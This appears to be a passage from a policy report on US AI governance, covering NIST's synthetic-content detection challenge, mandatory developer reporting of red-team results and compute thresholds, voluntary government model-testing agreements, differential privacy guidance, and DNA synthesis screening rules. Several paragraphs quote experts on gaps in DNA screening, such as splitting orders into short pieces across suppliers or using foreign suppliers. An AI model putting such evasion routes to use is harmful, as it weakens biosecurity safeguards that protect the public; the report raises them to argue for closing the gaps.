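The department does not seem to have issued separate guidance. Baker McKenzie calls AI 100-4 a "guidance report", but NIST's summary of its scope closely follows the order's list for the first step, and its conclusion describes the report as groundwork for better methods. Even if AI 100-4 also counted as the guidance, the budget office would have had until May 2025 to instruct agencies, and the revocation ended that duty. There is no clear sign that the office or the purchasing council took the later steps, though either may have done related work under another authority.

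NIST has kept *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues, 2024) available. Its catalogue entry, updated in February 2026, carried no withdrawal notice on 30 March 2026. The report still refers readers to the draft misuse-risk guidance, with a note that NIST will publish a final version.

### The human-or-AI challenge

NIST's testing programme for synthetic content lasted longer than the sequence in section 4.5. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*, the agency launched the programme in April 2024, on the same day as the draft report, as a series of challenges to help develop ways of telling human-made content from AI-generated content.

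In the pilot, some teams used AI to summarise collections of articles, and others built detectors to distinguish those summaries from human-written ones. NIST (2025) counted 48 valid submissions from six generator teams and 348 from 11 detector teams.

NIST mainly measured the chance that a detector would give a randomly chosen AI summary a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. On this measure, a perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. In *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025) reported that some generators could fool most detectors, and that some detectors could catch almost all generators.

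In the final round, one detector scored above 0.996 against 26 sets of AI summaries, including a set that NIST had made with GPT-4. Another scored 0.997 against seven sets from one team but only 0.497 against two other sets from the same team. It confidently rated the summaries in those two sets as human. A detector's success against some of a team's output is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against the rest.

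Iyer and colleagues also found that scores generally improved over three rounds. This is weak evidence of technical progress, because each round used different test material and only six of the 11 outside detector teams remained by the last round. The teams that left may have been the weaker ones. The pilot covered only summaries, and assumed that either a person or an AI system had written the whole of each one.

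NIST published these results in June 2025, five months after the revocation, and has since expanded the programme. NIST's *GenAI* describes a 2026 text challenge in which some teams write prompts that lead a model to produce accurate or deliberately misleading narratives. Detectors must classify each text as AI-written or not and estimate what share of the public would believe it. NIST says the misleading texts will help train detectors. Although the Trump administration had told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, the agency was still studying how misleading text persuades people.

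NIST scheduled a trial run of the text challenge for September and October 2026 but set no dates for the main phases. In October, it still described the trial submissions as coming soon. It also listed a challenge on embedding and detecting image watermarks as under way, although it had not yet released the evaluation plan. Further challenges on generating and detecting images and audio were to follow. On the programme's page, NIST now calls the material that detectors have to identify "super intelligence content".

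### The same aims in later law and policy

Congress addressed part of the problem in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. AI 100-4 covers fingerprinting methods that could help find those copies, but the Act does not cite it. The Act deals with publication and removal, while much of NIST's advice is about preventing models from producing the images.

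The AI Action Plan of July 2025 returned to detection by recommending that NIST consider turning a deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline. The plan presents this as a way to help courts deal with fake evidence. It does not cite AI 100-4 either. Iyer and colleagues do cite AI 100-4, for its classification of detection methods, but their paper is also a NIST publication.

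## Reporting by developers of dual-use models

All of NIST's guidance under the 2023 order was voluntary, but section 4.2 of the order was meant to bind companies. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to file reports, including the results of their red-team tests. The department ran one compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Since then the federal government has mostly relied on developers to share this information voluntarily.

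### What section 4.2 required

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents steer industry towards the needs of national defence and collect information about what it can supply. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on three subjects:

- *Training:* current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers.
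- *Weights:* who owns and holds the model's weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protect them.
- *Red-team results:* how the finished model performed in relevant tests, and what the company did to make it safer.

The duty extended to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model, so a company could have to report before it had a model to test. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they planned to train a model on it.

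The order required companies to follow NIST's red-teaming guidance once it existed. Until then, they had to disclose any tests they had run on four dangers, from biological weapons to self-replication, but they did not have to run those tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to disclose on that subject. NIST never published a dedicated red-teaming guide, so there was never a clear point at which the temporary rule ended.

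Section 4.2 did not tie the reports to a model's release date or let the government block a release, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy made the duty sound stricter than it was by calling it "premarket reporting".

In a separate part of the section, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Companies that resold American cloud services abroad would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' identities.

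### The computing thresholds

The order told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting, and set temporary ones based on computing power in the meantime. They covered:

- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

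A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the model makes its prediction using about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

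6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the order's threshold, though nearly four times the EU's. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that size. An invented model with one trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would be well over the line:

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁶

Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula, so a model with a trillion parameters can fall far below the reporting threshold. The formula leaves out much of the computation in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones.

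Training a model with 10 billion parameters on two trillion letters of DNA would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just enough to require a report under the temporary threshold for biological data. The model would have too few parameters to fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the threshold applied to "any model" that exceeded it. The order doesn't explain why this threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A likely reason is that a specialised model needs much less computing than a chatbot to become good at biology.

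The number of chips in a reportable cluster depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical maximum of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common format for training:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips

Reaching the threshold would take roughly 44,000 of the newer B200s, which each perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Both chips are faster at lower precision, and the order did not say which precision to use, so an owner could get a different count by using another figure from the same data sheet.

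A cluster at the cluster reporting threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would be far below the threshold but could still train a reportable model in about five months. Some developers would therefore have to report their models even though their clusters were too small to report.

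### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys industries important to defence. BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the permanent rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register, describes the survey.

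BIS did not name the companies or publish their answers. The Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the President decides that withholding the information would harm national defence. This secrecy protects trade secrets and details of security measures, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the companies answered fully or whether officials learned anything useful.

### The rule that BIS proposed

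The survey was a single request, and BIS wanted regular reports. It announced a proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The rule would have required companies to email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if they were carrying out a reportable activity or planned to within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped its reportable work would still have to confirm this for seven quarters.

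BIS also proposed changing the thresholds.

| Subject | Temporary threshold in the 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster performance | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |
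| Cluster connections | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

"Sparsity" lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros. Nvidia's advertised speeds are twice as high with sparsity as without it, so an owner using the higher figure would reach the reporting threshold with half as many chips. The proposed wording removed that ambiguity. The faster connection speed would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-site condition might have added others spread over neighbouring buildings.

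BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. It thought the model threshold was higher than the computing used for "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the rule would have applied mainly to the next generation of models.

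BIS's questions would have covered the order's three subjects, plus other information about safety and reliability or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS presented all four subjects as requirements of the order, but the fourth is not in section 4.2's list. It would have let officials ask about dangers unforeseen in 2023.

The proposed text also dropped the link to NIST's guidance. It called for results from "relevant AI red-team testing" and copied the order's broad definition of red-teaming, so companies could have reported very different kinds of tests. BIS could have dealt with this by asking precise questions, but it would then have had to decide for itself what makes a good test, a job Biden had given NIST.

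### When officials would have learned about a model

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and a company planned to train the hypothetical model above from 1 September 2025 to 20 February 2026, then release it on 1 April.

The company would first have notified BIS on 15 April 2025, because the September start fell within the next six months. Officials would then have had more than four months to ask how it planned to protect the training process and the weights, a period that an annual survey could easily have missed.

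The red-team results would have arrived much later. BIS might have sent questions the day after the notice of 15 January 2026, with answers due on 15 February. The model would still have been in training, so the company could have reported only early tests. Its next notice would have been due on 15 April, two weeks after the release, and BIS might not have received the final results until mid-May.

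A company could have volunteered them sooner, and BIS still had its general power to demand information. But on the ordinary schedule, the rule was better suited to tracking who was training large models than to checking a particular model before its public release.

Some commenters wanted the rule to do more. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked for broader quarterly reports that would more accurately show companies' red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential way for employees to report concerns, and a registry of chips to help officials find large clusters. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also proposed a voluntary route for employees and outsiders to report. Their reports would have been valuable because, under the rule, officials would have depended heavily on companies' own accounts.

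### Could the Defense Production Act support the rule?

BIS relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when needed to administer or enforce the Act. Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

The most basic objection is that a law about defence production is an odd basis for supervising companies that mostly sell chatbots and writing tools. BIS answered that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that the government needs to know whether American companies can supply suitable models and whether those models are reliable and hard to attack. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and "any directly related activity", which helps BIS's case. But most of BIS's examples,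 such as AI that pilots aircraft, were not general-purpose models, so its case depended on what dual-use foundation models might later do for defence.

A narrower objection is that the phrase "industry studies" suggests an occasional survey, not permanent quarterly reports. The wording favours BIS, however, because the Act says the power to obtain information "includes" such studies, so the power is not limited to them. The same section also mentions requiring reports and records.

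Opponents could also have argued that BIS was using its power to collect information to regulate safety. The Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic or political importance, and Congress has never clearly told BIS to supervise AI development. BIS could have replied that it proposed no safety standard or licence, so a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. The direct cost would also have been small, since the rule would have affected at most 15 companies.

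The questions about training plans and stolen weights have the clearest connection to defence supply. Questions about self-replication are harder to fit under the Act, although BIS argued that the government has to prepare for hostile groups using dangerous models. A government file on how every leading developer protects its weights would be a target for spies. BIS acknowledged that the reported information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it.

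The Institute for Law & AI noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for failing to report. Based on the public comments, it thought a court challenge was unlikely and expected the requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped the proposal. BIS never put the rule into effect, so its legality remains unsettled.

### A rule neither finished nor clearly withdrawn

The policy tracker AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still described the rule as a proposal in a summary based on a copy from 15 November. Trump revoked the order two months later, but the Commerce Department's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still included the rule, listing it at the "final rule stage". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*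 (2025) reported the listing that September.

That listing does not show that anyone was working on the rule. Agencies often carry old entries from one agenda to the next, and this one was not marked as new. A 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so it might have left out a domestic reporting rule whatever its status.

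There is no sign of a final rule or of a formal notice withdrawing the proposal. The administration most likely abandoned it without an announcement. The revocation removed the President's instruction to collect the information, but BIS could still do so by sending another survey under the Act.

There is also no public evidence that any company reported under section 4.2 after the revocation. Any reports would have been confidential, so some companies may still have reported. But they had little reason to continue, because the quarterly dates never became binding. Developers may still owe separate reports under state laws.

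### Testing agreements with companies that agree to them

In August 2024, before the rule was proposed, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. NIST's list of the institute's news includes two pre-release model tests that the institute ran with its British counterpart.

The unit, renamed CAISI, renegotiated its earlier partnerships and signed up three more developers in May 2026. Its testing therefore grew under an administration that had ended mandatory reporting.

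These agreements are better than the rule in one respect. Under section 4.2, officials would have read a company's description of its own tests. With access to the model, CAISI can run its own tests and may find something the company missed or played down. It can also run them before release, when the company still has time to add safeguards.

But a company can refuse to sign a testing agreement. The Institute for Law & AI made this point about earlier voluntary commitments, under which companies share only what they want, when they want. Developers that distrust the government or have something to hide are the most likely to refuse. Testing agreements also don't replace a general duty to disclose planned training runs, how weights are protected and where clusters are located.

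CAISI can test some models without the developer's permission. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Such tests give officials an independent view of a model, but only after anyone can download it.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump addressed early access to advanced models in an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order does not require developers to disclose anything. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes two steps in section 3. Agencies first develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They then design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The framework is due by 1 August 2026, according to Latham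 & Watkins (2026).

The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", who also get it early to strengthen critical infrastructure defences. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that Trump rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted only 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials involved in consultations.

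Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump cancelled the earlier version because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness. A source told Axios that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still had influence there, secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Sacks also sought a clause saying that section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. That clause would not stop a later president from requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, since a company can report on a model without asking permission to release it.

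NIST has a smaller role in this arrangement than it had under Biden. Axios lists it among the agencies developing the classified tests, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models are covered. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has more experience with cyberattacks. But while anyone could calculate whether a model crossed the earlier 10²⁶ threshold, outside researchers can't check a classified one, and a developer may struggle to predict whether its model will meet it.

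The June order is also narrower than section 4.2, since a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. For cyberattacks, however, the new test measures the ability that worries officials, while the old one used computing power as a rough substitute. An efficient model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could be covered in 2026, although it would have fallen below the 2023 threshold.

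*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as a signal that models with advanced cyber skills may need closer coordination between companies and the government. Some developers may therefore find it hard to refuse, especially if they sell to federal agencies, but the order gives the government no penalty to impose on those that refuse.

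### The incident practices of October 2026

In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices are voluntary and include notifying the government. A developer could therefore keep an incident private without breaking any rule in the document.

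## Guidance on privacy, DNA synthesis screening and standards abroad

The 2023 order also gave NIST three smaller tasks that had little to do with supervising AI developers: writing guidelines on differential privacy, working with companies that make DNA to order, and planning how to promote AI standards abroad. NIST finished the privacy guidelines six weeks after Trump revoked the order. In November 2026 the White House gave the agency a much larger role in DNA screening than Biden had. NIST finalized the standards plan in July 2024, but it is unclear whether the agency still follows it.

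### How differential privacy works

Suppose a state reports that 12 people in a village receive a disability benefit. A neighbour who already knows that exactly 11 villagers other than a woman called Ana receive it can conclude that Ana does too, even though the state published no names.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random "noise" to the figure, so the state might publish 11 or 14. Epsilon (ε) measures how much the result can depend on any one person. For every possible result, the following has to hold, whichever way round the two cases are:

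probability of the result with Ana's record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

A smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, a standard method adds noise that averages 1/ε in size. If the neighbour starts out 50% sure about Ana, the figures are:

| Epsilon | Most that Ana's record can change the probability of a result | Highest the neighbour's 50% suspicion can rise | Average error in the count |
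|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 10 people |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1 person |
| 5 | 148 times | 99% | 0.2 people |

At an epsilon of 5, rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number would usually give the true count, so Ana has almost no protection. At an epsilon of 0.1 she is well protected, but the average error is ten people, which makes a count of 12 useless. The same error would hardly matter in a city with 12,000 recipients.

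Epsilons also add up. If the state published the village's count every week for 50 weeks, with fresh noise and an epsilon of 0.1 each time, the total would be 5. The neighbour could average the 50 figures to cancel out much of the noise.

### Checking a vendor's claim

The order called for guidelines to help federal agencies judge differential privacy protections, including in AI. Developers can train a model with differential privacy to limit what it reveals about any one person in its training data.

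NIST published a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) on 11 December 2023 and the final version, SP 800-226, on 6 March 2025. Two of its four authors work at NIST, and the others are at the University of Vermont and the software company Galois.

In its announcement of the final version, NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy can't support that guarantee, because it only limits how much a published result adds to what someone already knows, and the limit may be very loose.

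The draft arranges the things to check as a pyramid, which Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes from the bottom up:

- *Data collection* is the base. An agency checks how the organisation gathers the raw data, who can see it, whom the system has to trust and what attacks it should withstand. Noise in a published table doesn't protect the original records from a thief.
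- *Algorithms and correctness* are in the middle. The method may be sound on paper while the software contains a mistake, such as adding too little noise.
- *Epsilon* is at the top, as the measure of how strong the guarantee is.

A vendor might offer a hospital a reasonable-sounding epsilon of 1 that protects each visit rather than each patient. A patient with 20 visits could then face a total epsilon of 20, which is practically no guarantee. The hospital should therefore ask whether the figure covers a visit or a person, and whether it applies to one release or to all of them.

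NIST added flow charts, interactive tools and sample code to show how different amounts of noise affect privacy and accuracy. It left each organisation to balance the two. Gary Howarth, one of the NIST authors, said there was "no simple answer" and that organisations have to decide each time they use differential privacy. He also warned that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise. This flexibility is easier to defend here than in NIST's advice on frontier models, because organisations can at least compare their choices using a common number, epsilon.

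### Finished after the revocation

The order's deadline for the privacy guidelines was 29 October 2024. NIST published a draft six weeks after Biden signed the order, but it didn't publish the final version until more than four months after the deadline, 45 days after the order was revoked.

This is direct evidence that NIST could use its own authority to finish work that Biden had ordered. In the draft's abstract, NIST (2023) said the publication fulfilled one of its assignments under the order, but the March 2025 announcement doesn't mention the order.

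The publication of SP 800-226 is weak evidence about what would happen to NIST's other drafts. By October 2024 NIST was already describing the final privacy guidelines as "due out soon", and the subject was not politically contentious. The misuse-risk guidance was still open for comment when SP 800-226 appeared, so it was further from completion, and its reception was less certain.

### Why an AI order covered DNA

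Concern about made-to-order DNA predates today's AI. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. They describe the practices that followed as a series of reactive steps by the government and private organisations.

Biden's order linked DNA synthesis screening to AI in one clause of section 4.4(b). The clause, as published in the Federal Register, says AI's capabilities could substantially increase the risk that people misuse synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and the related molecule RNA).

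An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but they would still have to obtain the physical material, often from a company that makes DNA to order. Screening those orders can work even if the person used a model with no safeguards, or no model at all.

The White House science office (OSTP) was to write the framework for screening DNA synthesis orders. Agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it. The Department of Homeland Security was to stress-test the screening.

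NIST began its technical work with industry on 16 February 2024, more than two months before its deadline, when it announced a cooperative agreement with a nonprofit research consortium to develop safety tools for synthetic biology. It called the agreement the next step in carrying out the order.

### What screening checks

A supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer seems suspicious. It then fulfils, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. The supplier might send a university laboratory with a known project a sequence that it would refuse to send to a stranger's home.

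OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, presenting it as a way to manage AI's risks while keeping its benefits for biology. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met basic information security requirements.

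Comparing sequences works best for threats already on a list. AI may weaken this method by helping people design sequences that do the same harm as a known toxin without closely resembling it. The framework was therefore due to change on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) writes in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would then have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. This is much harder, and Ram noted on 2 October that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

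### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

The revocation in January 2025 did not withdraw OSTP's framework. Trump addressed the framework separately on 5 May 2025, in Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says agencies would "revise or replace" the framework under that order.

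The replacement was due in August 2025 and came 15 months late. In the meantime, the framework's standing was unclear. ChinaTalk wrote that the administration had "nixed" it, while Ram was still treating the October 2026 change as a deadline that still applied.

The White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, describes the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use a NIST-verified screener for every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of a sequence. They must also check their customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at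 least eight years.

The same purchasing rule covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

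*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, describes this as a change from voluntary practice to a firm requirement. That slightly overstates the change, since the 2024 framework was already a condition of federal funding. But the framework let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, and now someone else has to check it.

### NIST as the examiner

Much of the checking falls to NIST. Its new duties correspond roughly to the work that Biden's order had set out:

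| Work under the 2023 order | NIST's duty under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Specifications for effective screening | Write the screening and verification standards |
| Best practices for managing databases of dangerous sequences | Maintain the list of such sequences and the algorithm for identifying them |
| Technical guides for suppliers | Standardise deadlines and procedures for reporting |
| Ways of checking that suppliers conform | Verify screeners |
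| Stress tests, assigned to Homeland Security | Red-team screeners and suppliers |

In 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to develop material for suppliers' "possible use". NIST still has no general power to regulate the industry, but under the 2026 policy, a supplier whose screener fails NIST's verification can't sell to federally funded laboratories, which are a large market.

NIST had kept working on the subject before the policy appeared. Its programme page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, was still current in August 2026. That month, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommended building on the agency's "maturing" benchmarks.

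But the new duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the White House did not provide enough money for them, according to 王. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, after a 340-day phase-in. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has a lot to do in very little time. If NIST verifies screeners late, suppliers can't qualify on schedule and grantees may have nowhere to buy synthetic DNA.

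### Gaps that the policy leaves

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that suppliers serving both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Someone working alone without a grant, the person officials should worry about most, can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

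Other specialists raised objections in 王's report. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but said someone could get around the 50-nucleotide minimum by ordering short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require it. Gronvall also said people can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

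Buyers could also avoid screening by ordering from foreign suppliers. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins argues, however, that access to the American market could lead foreign companies to adopt screening without a treaty.

Congress could close the domestic gap. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier and authorises NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes another bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would direct NIST to develop technical standards.

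The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in support of mandatory screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They give up little by supporting it, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden. Leaders of DNA manufacturers signed too, and their support is more persuasive, though established companies that already screen would benefit if cheaper rivals had to do the same.

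A law would also last longer than NSTM-6, which a later president can revise. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow given that the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) was already stressing the need for regular updates in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025).

### The plan for AI standards abroad

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5) covers technical standards that companies, governments and researchers in different countries agree on. NIST said the plan was meant to promote the development and use of such standards worldwide, along with cooperation and information sharing. If two countries define and test an AI system's accuracy differently, a company may have to test the same product twice. With a shared standard, one set of results could serve both markets. American methods such as the AI RMF would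 have more influence if they shaped that standard.

The plan set a direction for the government's work, so its value depends on whether officials continue to use it. In October 2024, NIST was still encouraging people to help bring its guidelines into international standards. The revocation then ended the duty to report progress to the President.

NIST continues its work on international standards under the 2020 law, but there is no clear evidence that AI 100-5 still guides that work. Officials could pursue much the same aims without consulting the plan. There is also no clear evidence that NIST has withdrawn it.

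## State laws that refer to the NIST documents

State legislatures can attach legal consequences to NIST's AI guidance, which NIST itself can't require companies to follow. Texas did so in a law that names the Generative AI Profile as a basis for a legal defence. Colorado based a similar defence on the AI RMF but repealed the defence before it took effect. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers that rely on outside standards more loosely.

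### How a statute can use voluntary guidance

A state law can make following the guidance a defence. Companies don't have to follow it, but if the state sues, having done so helps them avoid liability. This encourages wider use of the guidance without the state having to write its own technical rules, and gives companies that keep good records some protection.

A legislature can instead require companies only to consider guidance. Colorado's 2024 act would have required businesses using high-risk AI to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF or a comparable standard. A business could have rejected a particular recommendation if it had a good reason.

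Auditors can also use guidance as a benchmark when checking whether a company manages its risks properly. If the statute doesn't list criteria, they may use NIST's.

### The defence in Texas

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, has no size threshold. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas or develops or deploys an AI system there, and forbids them to develop or deploy AI that:

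- intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime;
- is intended to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group;
- has the sole purpose of infringing people's constitutional rights;
- has the sole purpose of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes.

Most of these bans depend on intent. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often by accident, the unequal results alone do not prove a violation.

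Under the defence in section 552.105(e), a court may not find a company liable if the company discovers its own violation through feedback from someone who believes there is a violation, through testing such as red-teaming, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

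So a company that follows the profile can escape liability only if it also found the violation through an internal review. A company that found the same violation through a red-team test would not need to have followed the profile.

Law firms have described the clause differently. Haynes Boone's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* describes a safe harbour from penalties for companies that follow the profile or a comparable framework. Baker Botts also lists compliance with NIST guidance as a separate defence, but names the AI RMF instead of the profile. The Texas Lawbook ties the defence to discovering a violation, which is closer to the clause's wording.

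The disagreement is understandable because the clause is awkwardly drafted, with the words "an internal review process" at the very end. The broad reading has some support, since the legislature told courts to interpret the act broadly and one of the act's aims is to encourage responsible AI development. But that reading would make the final four words pointless, and the act also aims to protect the public. A company would be unwise to rely on the broad reading. Best Lawyers advises combining alignment with NIST and documented internal testing, which is safer because it prepares a company for either interpretation.

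### A hiring company in court

Suppose a software company in Austin sells a tool that ranks job applicants. To please a client, one of its managers sets the tool to mark down anyone over 50. The company's internal review finds the setting three months later and removes it, but by then the client has rejected ten people because of it. (The case is invented.)

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. When someone complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can demand documents from the company about the tool's purpose, training data and known limitations, and about how the company measures its performance and monitors it.

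If the attorney general concludes that the company broke the law, the company gets written notice and has 60 days to prevent a lawsuit by correcting the violation, documenting how it did so, and changing its policies to prevent another. Many cases would probably end at this stage, without anyone consulting the NIST profile.

But the attorney general might argue that the company can't cure this violation because the jobs have gone to other people. The penalty for an incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000. If the court counted each rejected applicant separately, the company would face between $800,000 and $2 million.

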